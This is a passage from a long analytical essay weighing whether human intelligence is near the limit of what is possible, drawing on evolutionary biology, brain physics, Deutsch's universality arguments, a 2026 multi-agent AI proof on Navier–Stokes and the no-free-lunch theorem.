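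These obstacles might have stopped even a dolphin as clever as a person. So the first species to start a civilization only has to be the first to combine enough intelligence with a suitable body, a social life and a place to farm, and earlier species may have been clever enough but lacked one of the others. If any of these arrived after sufficient intelligence did, intelligence could be well above the minimum by then.

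In the human line, though, intelligence did arrive late. Human ancestors walked upright and made stone tools long before their brains reached modern size. Chimpanzees have hands and live on land in groups, yet they have accumulated hardly any culture, so the obstacle seems to be mostly mental. Dolphins and octopuses show that the model can fail for some animals, but it is still reasonable to think that apes were held back by a lack of intelligence, or at least of the capacity for culture.

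### Why the minimum says nothing about the maximum

If humans are close to the minimum, as Bostrom claims, they are near the bottom of the range of minds that could start a civilization. The argument for near-optimality is about how far they are from the top, which we can't work out without knowing how wide the range is. Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* (2018) makes this step in one sentence, inferring that humans are far less intelligent than is physically possible because they have roughly the minimum intelligence needed for a technological civilization.

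The inference fails if the range is narrow. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player with just enough skill never to lose can draw with a perfect opponent. The person Lindbergh was answering took this position about minds. He accepted that humans may be the dumbest universal learners, minds that could learn anything any mind could learn, but held that there is no higher kind of mind.

Much better air-breathing animals came later, which is how we know the first ones were poor at living on land. Nobody has seen what comes after the first civilization-building species, so Lindbergh's comparison relies on an unstated assumption that civilization is like lungs and wings. Many first attempts do turn out to be far from the best possible, such as the Wright brothers' first flight, which covered 37 metres. But people remember the Wright brothers because aircraft improved so much afterwards, and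 a list of such cases leaves out inventions that hardly improved.

Differences among people are some direct evidence of the width. Lindbergh cites the mathematician John von Neumann as proof that a human can be far cleverer than most without serious drawbacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky adds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than average. So there is at least that much room above the typical person, even without a new kind of brain. But because von Neumann was human, his example doesn't show how much room there is above the best humans.

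The minimum intelligence needed to start farming depends on such things as how plants grow and how people can organize their work, while the maximum possible intelligence depends on physics and computation. Nothing obvious connects the two, so a species near the minimum would also be near the maximum only by coincidence, unless the range is narrow for some reason, as it is in noughts and crosses.

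The argument is weaker against the claim that humans are at a biological limit. Human ancestors might have become steadily cleverer until the drawbacks of bigger or better brains outweighed the benefits, then stayed at that level until the climate made farming possible. They would then have been at the limit of what evolution could do with a brain. This would not require a coincidence, because any level of intelligence above the minimum needed for civilization would have been enough. The skulls are at least consistent with this, since human brains had stopped growing by the time farming began.

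## Whether evolution has brought the human brain near its limit

*Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) recounts how human brains roughly tripled in size over 2.5 million years. They then stopped growing. Throughout that time people differed in mental ability, and children inherited some of the difference. If a cleverer brain had been both possible and useful, natural selection should have favoured it. On this view, brains stopped growing because the disadvantages of any further gain in intelligence would have outweighed the benefits. This is the best biological argument that humans are near-optimal, because it doesn't depend on comparing them with other species.

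### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this argument into a test for proposed ways of improving people, such as a drug that strengthens memory. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why, if the change would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved to be that way. They accept three kinds of explanation, and advise suspecting a hidden drawback if none fits.

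The trade-offs may have changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. For a forager who often went hungry, a brain that used more energy could be a net disadvantage even if it thought better. Someone with plenty of food would hardly notice the extra energy use.

People may also want something that evolution does not favour. For example, they value contraception because it prevents reproduction, which natural selection rewards. Bostrom and Sandberg make the same point about mathematical ability, which can be worth having even if it never helped anyone to have children. Controlling the world is also a different goal from reproducing. In a group, a likeable person can often get by on other people's cleverness, as Kaura points out in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, so selection may have rewarded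 charm at the expense of reasoning.

Finally, some improvements are out of evolution's reach. No animal could grow silicon chips in its head, however useful. Selection can also miss improvements that take several steps, because it preserves a change only if the change helps straight away. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest the human appendix as an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so gradual shrinking may never get rid of it.

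Selection can also be slow. Suppose that a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage s, and that the ratio of mutated to ordinary genes grows by a factor of about e^s in each generation. To spread from 0.01 per cent of the population to half of it, the mutation needs about

ln(9,999) / s ≈ 9.2 / s

generations. With an advantage of 10 per cent, that is 92 generations, or about 2,300 years. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, it is 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, which is most of the time that anatomically modern humans have existed. Bostrom and Sandberg give these figures for recessive mutations, but a recessive mutation helps only people who inherit it from both parents, so it would take far longer from such a rare start. A slight improvement to the brain could easily still be spreading.

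The biological argument therefore gives some reason to think that no small change to foragers' brains with few biological drawbacks would have helped them leave many more descendants. We can infer little from it about large changes, or about what would help well-fed people control the world.

### Why more focus can make people worse at a task

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig took up the same puzzle in 2011. Researchers had improved the memory of mice with a seemingly trivial change to their brain chemistry, and Hills and Hertwig asked why nothing similar had become common in nature. They answered that having more of a mental ability is often no better.

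Hills and Hertwig use attention as an example. A person working on one problem usually gains less from each further second, but switching to another problem also takes time. If F(t) is the gain from staying on a problem for t seconds, and switching takes T seconds, the average gain per second is F(t) / (t + T). Setting F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and T = 5 gives the following results.

| Seconds before switching | Average payoff per second |
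|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.040 |

A drug that lengthens attention would help someone who gives up after one second but harm someone who already switches after three. Experiments with stimulants fit this pattern. In 2005, Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In 2009, Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamine and tested them on a word-association puzzle. Low scorers improved, while high scorers got worse.

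Strengthening one ability may also weaken another. Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian with a seemingly unlimited memory, complained that he was bad at remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression.

These results suggest that many people's attention is already fairly well tuned, and that simple drugs are unlikely to make them much cleverer. But the calculation finds the best setting for a given brain, and a different brain could do better. If a brain did everything twice as fast, including switching, its highest payoff per second would double. Hills and Hertwig say that their argument does not show that the mind is optimally designed.

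### Energy, birth, delay and noise

A bigger or faster brain would have run into physical constraints, the most familiar of which is energy. The brain accounts for about 60 per cent of a newborn's metabolism, so a larger one would have been a burden on mothers as well as babies. Energy seems to have made bigger brains harder to sustain, but not impossible. Hofman cites a calculation that the brain could grow to at least ten times its present size before heat and metabolism alone stopped it, because the heart and blood vessels could evolve to supply it.

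Birth is another constraint, because a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that is also suited to walking upright. Caesarean sections have partly removed this limit. The brain could also have evolved to grow more after birth, which is why Hofman doubts that birth limits adult brain size. But Bostrom and Sandberg note that a longer helpless childhood was far more dangerous for foragers than it is today.

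Size is also only part of what makes a brain capable. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in humans at about 0.4, which when squared means that differences in size are associated with only about 16 per cent of the variation in ability.

Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, or ten centimetres per millisecond, but most fibres are much slower. In thin fibres without an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly with the square root of diameter, so a fibre must be four times as thick, and take up sixteen times the volume, to carry signals twice as fast. Thicker fibres also push neurons further apart, which increases the distance signals have to travel.

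*Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* calculates how large a network can be if nearly all its neurons are close enough to connect and signals can take no more than about a millisecond. The limit is close to the size of a cortical column, a small cylinder of tissue that repeats across the surface of the brain. Wiring takes up about 60 per cent of the grey matter, close to the share that minimizes local delays. In these respects, the brain's layout looks near-optimal for the materials it is made of.

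The number of connections can also grow faster than the number of units they link. Linking each of U units to all the others takes U(U − 1) connections, so ten times as many units need about a hundred times as many connections. Brains avoid most of this increase by connecting mainly neighbouring neurons. Even so, long-distance wiring makes up about 35 per cent of a human brain, compared with 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's. Hofman's model predicts that this wiring would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the human size.

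Thinner fibres would save space, but noise limits how thin they can be. A nerve fibre carries signals by opening protein channels that let charged atoms through its membrane, and heat makes some of these channels open at random. In a thin fibre, a few random openings can set off a false signal.

*Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) simulated thin nerve fibres on a computer because they are hard to record from. A simulated fibre 0.2 micrometres thick produced about one false signal a second. Below about 0.1 micrometres, false signals were so frequent that the fibre could not communicate. Many real fibres are not much thicker than that. One common type in the cerebellum averages 0.2 micrometres, and the fibres that connect nearby cells in the cortex average 0.3.

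Noise also blurred the timing of genuine signals. In the simulated 0.2-micrometre fibre, each signal carried about 3.5 bits of information where it started but only 2.6 bits two millimetres further on. Channels have little room to become more sensitive, because the random movement of nearby ions limits how accurately a single channel can sense voltage. In the roughly ten microseconds a channel has to respond, the limit is about 10 millivolts, and real channels come close to it.

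Hofman concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, but his estimates leave some room for improvement. In his model, a primate brain reaches its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human size. That figure is weak evidence because it is the size at which the parts of the brain outside the cortex reach their greatest volume in the model, and processing capacity need not peak there. He also cites a 1995 model by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in which the human brain falls 20 to 30 per cent below the best possible processing ability for a brain of its kind. The best brain in that model was about twice as large as a human's. If that model is roughly right, the human brain is near-optimal among brains built from neurons on the present plan.

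### Whether these limits apply to thinking itself

Kaura accepts that brains face such constraints, but replies that they apply to living tissue, not to thinking in general. A machine doesn't have to fit through a birth canal or survive a famine. Electronic signals travel at about half the speed of light, more than a million times as fast as signals in the fastest nerve fibres.

Kaura also believes that the brain is poorly designed and stuck on a "very local hilltop". Small changes would make it worse, but much better designs may exist that evolution could not reach step by step. As evidence, Kaura points out that people's most accurate reasoning is formal, like a statistical calculation, and that it is slow and takes them great effort. A machine could have such methods built in.

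The reply is convincing about size and speed, since engineers can already build machines that are far larger and faster than any brain. It is less convincing about design, because Kaura gives no estimate of how much more an artificial brain could do with the same energy, and evolved brains aren't necessarily inefficient. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks brains are about as efficient as conventional hardware can be.

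### The least energy that computing requires

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. It has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another, so each could erase more than 30 million bits a second. But the average synapse handles only about one signal every two seconds, so by this measure the brain seems to waste nearly all its energy. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated in 2021 that the brain was about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows.

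Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that comparing the brain with the Landauer minimum is misleading, because that minimum applies only to bits that are erased infinitely slowly or are as likely to be wrong as right. Heat accidentally flips a switch with energy E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), so limiting errors to one in 10¹⁵ would take about 35 kT, or fifty times the Landauer minimum.

A computer also has to move information. Cannell estimates that a conventional wire loses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules for each bit it carries one nanometre, which agrees well with measurements on computer chips. His figures imply that the brain has about a billion metres (10¹⁸ nanometres) of wiring, which carries about 10 bits a second. Multiplying these gives a minimum power of about 1 watt, or about 0.1 watts if the signals can be less reliable.

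Synapses also do more than switch on and off. Cannell treats each signal at a synapse as a multiplication, in which the strength of the connection scales the incoming signal. The brain represents these quantities as amounts of electric charge, which vary randomly, so it needs many charged particles to average out the variation. To match the precision of an 8-bit digital multiplication, a synapse needs about 100,000 particles. At 10¹⁴ multiplications a second and roughly 10⁻²⁰ joules per particle, the multiplications need at least about 0.1 watts. Cannell allows for up to 1 watt, because the brain may do more than 10¹⁴ multiplications a second.

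The two minimums add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts, while Cannell assumes the brain uses about 10. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size.

Others dispute the physics, notably in the reply *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. One objection is that the energy used to raise a high barrier against accidental bit flips need not all be lost as heat. In principle, a slow enough process can erase a bit very reliably at close to Landauer's minimum.

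Critics also ask why a computer should represent a number with many charged particles when eight binary digits would do. Cannell answers that a digital multiplier needs so many switches and wires that it saves little energy at 8-bit precision. He concedes that light can carry information over long distances with much less loss than a wire, but thinks optical parts are too bulky for the short connections that dominate a chip.

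Two physicists interviewed by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also expressed doubts. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. The nerves that signal a leg to kick, for example, use far more energy than such a simple message requires. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected signalling along nerve fibres to be very far from the limit too, although he had found that cells build proteins very efficiently.

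Cannell could accept much of this, because he agrees that the brain uses far more energy than the bare Landauer figure. His claim is about conventional machines, which lose the energy of every signal they send. He estimates that a 2021 graphics chip used about 300 watts to do roughly as much arithmetic as a brain does on 10 watts. By that estimate the brain is much more efficient than existing hardware, but this doesn't show that physics rules out something much better.

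### Why efficiency does not limit total ability

Even if Cannell is right, the limit applies to what a brain can do per watt, and a large data centre uses millions of times as many watts as a brain does. Critics made this point by imagining an artificial brain the size of a factory. Cannell agrees that machines can surpass people, and *Brain Efficiency* describes a future with up to a trillion artificial minds on the scale of a human brain. He instead uses the brain's efficiency to argue that an AI could not rapidly redesign itself to get vastly more intelligence out of similar hardware.

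More power can also make thinking faster. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine using 10 watts at the brain's speed would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times as fast. It could then do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Running a million times as fast would take 10 megawatts, which would make a brain-sized machine hotter than the surface of the sun. Engineers could spread the hardware through a building to cool it, but signals would then have further to travel, which would cancel some of the gain in speed.

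Cannell's analysis also leaves out the quality of people's methods of thinking, including the techniques they learn for discovering physical laws or choosing investments. He concedes that the brain is probably very inefficient at tasks such as multiplying large numbers, which a pocket calculator does better on a tiny fraction of a watt. A brain could therefore be close to the limit in energy per operation and still use far more operations than a problem requires.

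### Whether culture ended selection for intelligence

Miles claims that no species will evolve past the human level. He bases this on the work of the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted human language among eight major transitions in the history of life. Miles argues that before language, the need to live in stable groups limited intelligence. Cleverer primates are better at cheating each other, so only small groups of them hold together. Chimpanzees and bonobos rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Naked mole-rats form colonies of up to 300, but they are severely inbred, and the queen attacks and often kills her rivals.

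Once people had brains complex enough to share ideas, unrelated people could form groups of many thousands. Miles says that culture rather than biology then held groups together, which left natural selection with nothing to act on. Intelligence therefore stopped rising, and he expects any other civilization in the universe to have an average IQ of about 100 for the same reason.

This does not follow, because selection can continue whatever holds a group together. It requires only that people differ in some trait, that their children partly inherit the difference, and that the trait affects how many children people have. The standard equation is

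R = h²S.

Here S is the parents' average, weighted by their number of children, minus the average of their whole generation. The heritability h² is the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences children reliably inherit, and R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If h² is 0.5 and parents average one IQ point above their generation, the next generation gains half a point. If this continued for 20 generations, or about 500 years, the gain would be 10 points.

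People differ in intelligence partly because of their genes. Researchers who compare identical twins with fraternal twins regularly find that genes account for a substantial share of the variation in test scores. These estimates depend on assumptions about how similarly twins are raised, and they apply only to the populations studied. But unless the estimates are badly wrong, selection has inherited variation to act on.

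Intelligence also seems to affect how many children people have. Bostrom and Sandberg note that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies. If any of that difference in IQ is genetic, natural selection is still acting on intelligence in those societies, but it tends to lower it.

Culture has caused some recent evolution. The ability to digest milk in adulthood spread within the past 10,000 years among peoples who kept dairy animals. Similarly, a society in which clever people had more surviving children would select for intelligence. Miles may be right that modern societies do not select for it, but that depends on who has children at present, which could change.

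Inherited variation also suggests room for improvement within human biology. Suppose that 1,000 gene variants each add the same small amount to mental ability, and that half of all copies in the population are the favourable version. Each person has two copies of each gene, so people have on average 1,000 favourable copies out of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 22. Someone with all 2,000 would be about 45 standard deviations above average. The benefits would surely stop adding up long before that, and the trade-offs that Hills and Hertwig describe could make some combinations harmful. But nobody comes close to having the full set, so existing human genes could probably produce people cleverer than any so far.

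Even if Miles were right about selection, his ceiling would be weak evidence that the human brain is near-optimal. He places it at the point where a species becomes able to sustain large-scale culture, which is close to where Bostrom places humans in calling them the stupidest species that could start a civilization. Evolution could have stopped there for lack of selection pressure, even if much better brains were possible. Miles also applies the limit only to minds that evolve naturally, and he worries that artificial minds could be dangerous because they would lack compassion.

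## Whether any mind could be more general than a human one

The limits on brains made of neurons don't apply to machines, so anyone who thinks that no mind could be much better than a human one needs an argument about minds in general. Some people argue that humans can already learn anything that any mind could learn, so there is no higher kind of mind to build. Others argue that no mind can be good at everything, so nothing could surpass humans at every task. These arguments conflict, because the first implies that the human mind is completely general, which the second rules out for any mind.

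### Universal learners and universal explainers

The forum writer DragonGod argued in 2022 that a typical human is closer in kind to the best possible mind than to a honeybee. On this view, minds became universal learners somewhere between bees and people, and DragonGod expects no further change of that sort. Some concepts are too big to fit in a person's head, but people can handle them with pen and paper or a laptop. A better mind might think faster and remember more, but DragonGod holds that it could not learn anything that humans can't. Lindbergh was replying to this argument when he compared humans to the first amphibians on land.

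The physicist David Deutsch came to a similar conclusion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which the forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length. He thinks people are "universal explainers", who can explain anything that has an explanation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He thinks that claiming people lack something no machine could supply amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

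Both writers rely on an analogy with computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described simple machines that read and write symbols on an endless tape. He proved that one of them, given the right program, can compute anything that any of the others can. Faster parts would save time but would not let it compute anything new.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, takes all thinking to be a form of computation, and any universal computer can imitate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, unless they run out of time or memory, and he expects technology to make up the difference in both. He therefore rejects the worry that machines might one day be to humans as humans are to insects.

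If this argument is sound, humans could eventually learn anything that any mind could, but they might still have much room to improve in what they can do in a limited time. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in a conversation hosted by Joseph Walker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch had remarked that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, and Pinker answered that nobody should try to play video games on it. With enough extra memory, the chip could compute everything that a data centre can. Humans could be universal in the same sense and still be as far below the best possible mind as the chip is below the data centre.

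Deutsch's own account of prehistory also implies that people can be universal explainers, by his standard, and still have very little control over the world. He thinks human ancestors could already think creatively before modern anatomy evolved, yet they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. The implication holds whatever the cause of the delay. Deutsch blames cultures that trained children out of having new ideas, whereas Richerson and Boyd would put more weight on climate and the slow accumulation of knowledge.

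### Running a program and understanding it

Turing's theorem is about machines that follow instructions, but a learner has to find the instructions, usually from limited experience, and nobody has defined "universal learner" precisely enough to prove that humans are one. One of DragonGod's readers raised this objection, and DragonGod's own discussion of ants shows why it matters. An ant's nervous system might also be a universal computer in principle, but nobody can teach an ant to run an arbitrary program. DragonGod concludes that humans have universal software and ants don't.

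Deutsch makes the same division between hardware and software in the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, where he guesses that someone could install a human mind in an ape's brain by changing the brain neuron by neuron. If even apes and ants may have universal hardware, that hardware can't be what makes humans special. The claim about humans therefore has to be about their software, which Turing's theorem does not cover.

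Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* gives the example of the Ackermann function, which has a short definition but grows so fast that its value at (5, 5) has too many digits to write down in the observable universe. A person with unlimited paper and time could work out that value step by step, but would still have no sense of what it meant or how it related to anything else. Another commenter argues that when people rely on a pencil for part of their thinking, the understanding belongs to the person and the pencil together. Someone who built a perfect atom-by-atom simulation of a human being might still not understand the simulated person.

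Deutsch could reply that understanding is itself a computation, so a brain with enough extra memory could run it too. But even a natural idea might require a thinker to hold 500 connected facts in mind at once. People can write the facts on paper, but they then have to look them up a few at a time, and they forget some while reading others.

Doing a machine's computations by hand can be enormously slower. By Cannell's figures, a 2021 graphics chip does roughly 10¹⁴ multiplications a second. A person doing one multiplication per second with pen and paper, without sleeping, would need about three million years to reproduce one second of the chip's work. So a person couldn't follow by hand, in a lifetime, even a thousandth of a second of such a machine's thought, unless it could be expressed much more briefly.

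People could use the chip instead of imitating it, but that saves the claim only by changing what it is about. If a machine does most of the thinking, its success is hardly evidence that unaided humans are near the limit. Genewein and colleagues restricted their human experts to the technology of 2010 because of the same difficulty. Deutsch expects people to add the new hardware to their own minds. Such people might well keep up with machines, but the comparison would then be between machines and what humans could become.

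Another objection is that nothing finite is universal. Turing's machine has endless tape, while brains and computers have limited memory, and a commenter concludes that there can be no "jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity". Deutsch told Walker that an ordinary computer behaves exactly like a universal machine as long as it doesn't reach its limits. That is a good answer for computers, but applying it to minds assumes that all the interesting ideas fit within a human brain's limits, which Rees doubted.

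People also can't settle the matter by looking for ideas they can't grasp. They might find a problem that nobody has solved, but it would look much the same whether its solution was beyond all humans or just undiscovered.

### Differences between people

People differ greatly in what they manage to learn, even though universality is supposed to be all or nothing. One of DragonGod's readers asked whether a person becomes a universal learner at an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. Anyone who thinks there is a sharp boundary should be able to say roughly where it is and why ten points matter so much more there than anywhere else. If the boundary is blurred, some people are more universal than others, and a machine might be more universal than any of them.

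Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on this in their interview. He cited a national survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults could not reliably do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these adults could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that for so many people the obstacle must be software. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. He thinks these adults could learn quantum computing if they had different interests and a different cultural background.

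Patel then asked why identical twins raised in different families still have similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that twins might share some unidentified trait that adoptive parents respond to without noticing. Being treated similarly, rather than having similar brains, could then explain the twins' scores. This is possible, but it makes his view very hard to test. Deutsch can attribute any failure to learn to a person's interests, culture or upbringing, and no experiment can control for unidentified traits.

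The evidence is compatible with a weaker version, in which nearly all healthy people cross some low threshold, such as learning a language, and then differ widely in how much they learn and how fast. That would not refute DragonGod's claim, which allows for any difference in speed. But if some adults would need centuries to learn what others learn in a year, the difference matters as much in practice as a difference in kind.

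### Whether speed, memory and numbers matter

DragonGod accepts that machines could have much more speed and memory than people, but doubts that these would help as much as it seems. Many useful problems involve searching through possibilities that multiply with each step. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ operations, a mind 1,000 times as fast can increase n by only about 10 in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a mind a million times as fast can increase it by about 20.

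That calculation is correct for exhaustive search, but clever players search selectively. The number of possible continuations in Go also multiplies with each move, yet KataGo becomes much stronger each time its speed doubles. It examines only the most promising lines, so extra speed helps it a lot even though it will never search more than a tiny part of the tree.

Small differences in reliability can also have large effects. One reader compared error rates of 5 per cent and 0.000001 per cent. If each step of a plan fails independently and any failure is fatal, a planner with the first error rate completes a hundred-step plan about six times in a thousand, while a planner with the second completes a million-step plan 99 per cent of the time. Greater reliability isn't a new kind of thinking, but it lets the second planner attempt projects that the first can't.

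A difference in knowledge can make one party's plans incomprehensible to the other, even if both could learn the same things. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) gives the example of showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. That person would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People in 1517 had brains like ours and could have learned the principle, but that potential would not have helped them understand the design until they had learned it.

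Another reader argued that an AI could become expert in every field and work on many tasks at the same time. DragonGod was persuaded that a machine could gain an enormous quantitative lead this way. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who is sceptical of much talk about superintelligence, also accepts that simulating a larger population of average humans at higher speed would accelerate scientific discovery.

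Adding more people helps less than one might expect, because people exchange ideas slowly. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves on an online forum with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky attributes the result to how little information people can convey through speech, which made it hard for the thousands to combine what they knew well enough to beat one well-practised player. One game is weak evidence, but the result fits the experiment in which groups of people did no better than individuals at moving a T-shaped load through a maze.

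### The Navier–Stokes proof

A mathematical result from September 2026 gives some idea of what speed and numbers can do together. Since the 1930s mathematicians had wondered whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and grows longer and thinner, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

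The company gave the problem to AI agents, programs that could run code, read stored web pages and message each other. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. A computer then checked the proof in Lean, a language for verifying mathematics, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also reports.

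If all 10,000 agents had worked the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century. The true figure is lower because OpenAI moved some agents over from other problems partway through. A mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to put in 880,000 hours. The agents also wrote about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, reading their output aloud at 150 words a minute, day and night, would take more than 1,200 years.

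In a smaller effort beforehand, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and proved that these equations can also produce infinite speeds, even with no outside force. The work took about 5,000 hours of agent time, or two and a half working years for one person. OpenAI then gave the Euler result to the Navier–Stokes agents as a starting point. It also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

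Deutsch could accept all of this without giving up universality, because people can study the proof and might have found it eventually. But no person can do a century of concentrated work, and Kasparov's game suggests that hiring 10,000 mathematicians for four days would not be a good substitute. If being near-optimal depends at least partly on solving problems in time to use the answers, humans were not near-optimal at solving this one.

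The result doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. OpenAI was using an internal model more capable than any it had released, and replaced it during the run with a version trained further. A single agent of the same quality might have succeeded after a century, or never. Some of the advantage may have come from better mathematical judgement, which would count against the view that only speed and memory separate minds.

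Credit is also disputed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already used a smooth outside force in August to get infinite speeds from the Euler equations. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach, and Buckmaster said he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He believes that OpenAI heard about the pair's progress and took up the same method. He had also been putting drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, and says he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained its model on them. He says in a public statement that he learned of OpenAI's proof during two conversations with the company on 6 September.

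OpenAI agrees that it began after hearing a rumour, but denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. In its announcement, it said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematical research, told reporters that the agents had solved the Euler problem in an entirely different way, though Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. If the central idea came from people, the result is weaker evidence of machine originality, but it is still evidence of how fast a large group of agents can turn a promising idea into a finished proof.

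### The no-free-lunch theorem

The opposing argument starts from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods of searching for good solutions to a problem. A problem f gives a score to every possible solution, and a method tries solutions one after another, using the scores it has seen to choose the next. For any two methods a and b, and any list of scores d that might turn up in the first m different tries,

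Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible problem f. Averaged over all problems, every method is equally likely to find any given set of scores. A method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on the rest.

The same thing happens in prediction. Suppose a guesser sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences, from 000 to 111. Each opening pair, such as 01, begins two of them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. There are four opening pairs, so every prediction rule is right for four of the eight sequences.

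Now suppose that the world produces only sequences whose last bit matches the first. That leaves 000, 010, 101 and 111.

| Rule for guessing the last bit | Correct over all eight sequences | Correct over the four that share the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Copy the second bit | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Always guess 0 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Guess the opposite of the first bit | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

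Once there is a pattern, some rules are much better than others. The theorem still holds because the good rule would do correspondingly badly on the four excluded sequences, but a guesser in this world will never encounter them.

The average over all problems consists almost entirely of problems without any pattern. Fewer than one in 500,000 long sequences of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more, because each would need its own shorter description and there are too few of those. The theorem gives every sequence equal weight, so its average mostly measures how well a method predicts noise.

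### Hoel and Chollet on specialized minds

Hoel knows that the theorem gives equal weight to problems nobody will ever face, so he relies on a broader principle that he thinks the theorem illustrates. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other species in every environment. That organism would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, breed faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can describe such an organism, but it could not exist, because adapting to one environment makes an organism less suited to others. Hoel thinks that, similarly, making a brain better at one kind of problem makes it worse at another, and that specialists will always beat a generalist at their own tasks.

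He supports this with research by Julian Togelius, who tested simple game-playing programs on a range of computer games and found none that did well at all of them. Hoel has since added a note to his essay, in which he accepts that single AI systems can now do well at many different tasks and says he expects AI with general abilities like a human's within his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

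François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argues in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that general intelligence does not exist, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. He writes that an octopus's intelligence is specialized in being an octopus and a human's in being human. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to use its eight arms. Because a mind depends on its body, surroundings and upbringing, he thinks improving the brain alone could not make it arbitrarily more intelligent, just as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't by itself increase a factory's output.

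### The replies from Yudkowsky and Kaura

Yudkowsky's main reply, in the MIRI essay, is that the actual world has patterns, so a mind doesn't have to predict noise. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting coin flips that dates from the eighteenth century. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

of being heads. After four heads and no tails, for example, it puts the chance of another head at 5/6. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than one that assumes a particular bias from the start.

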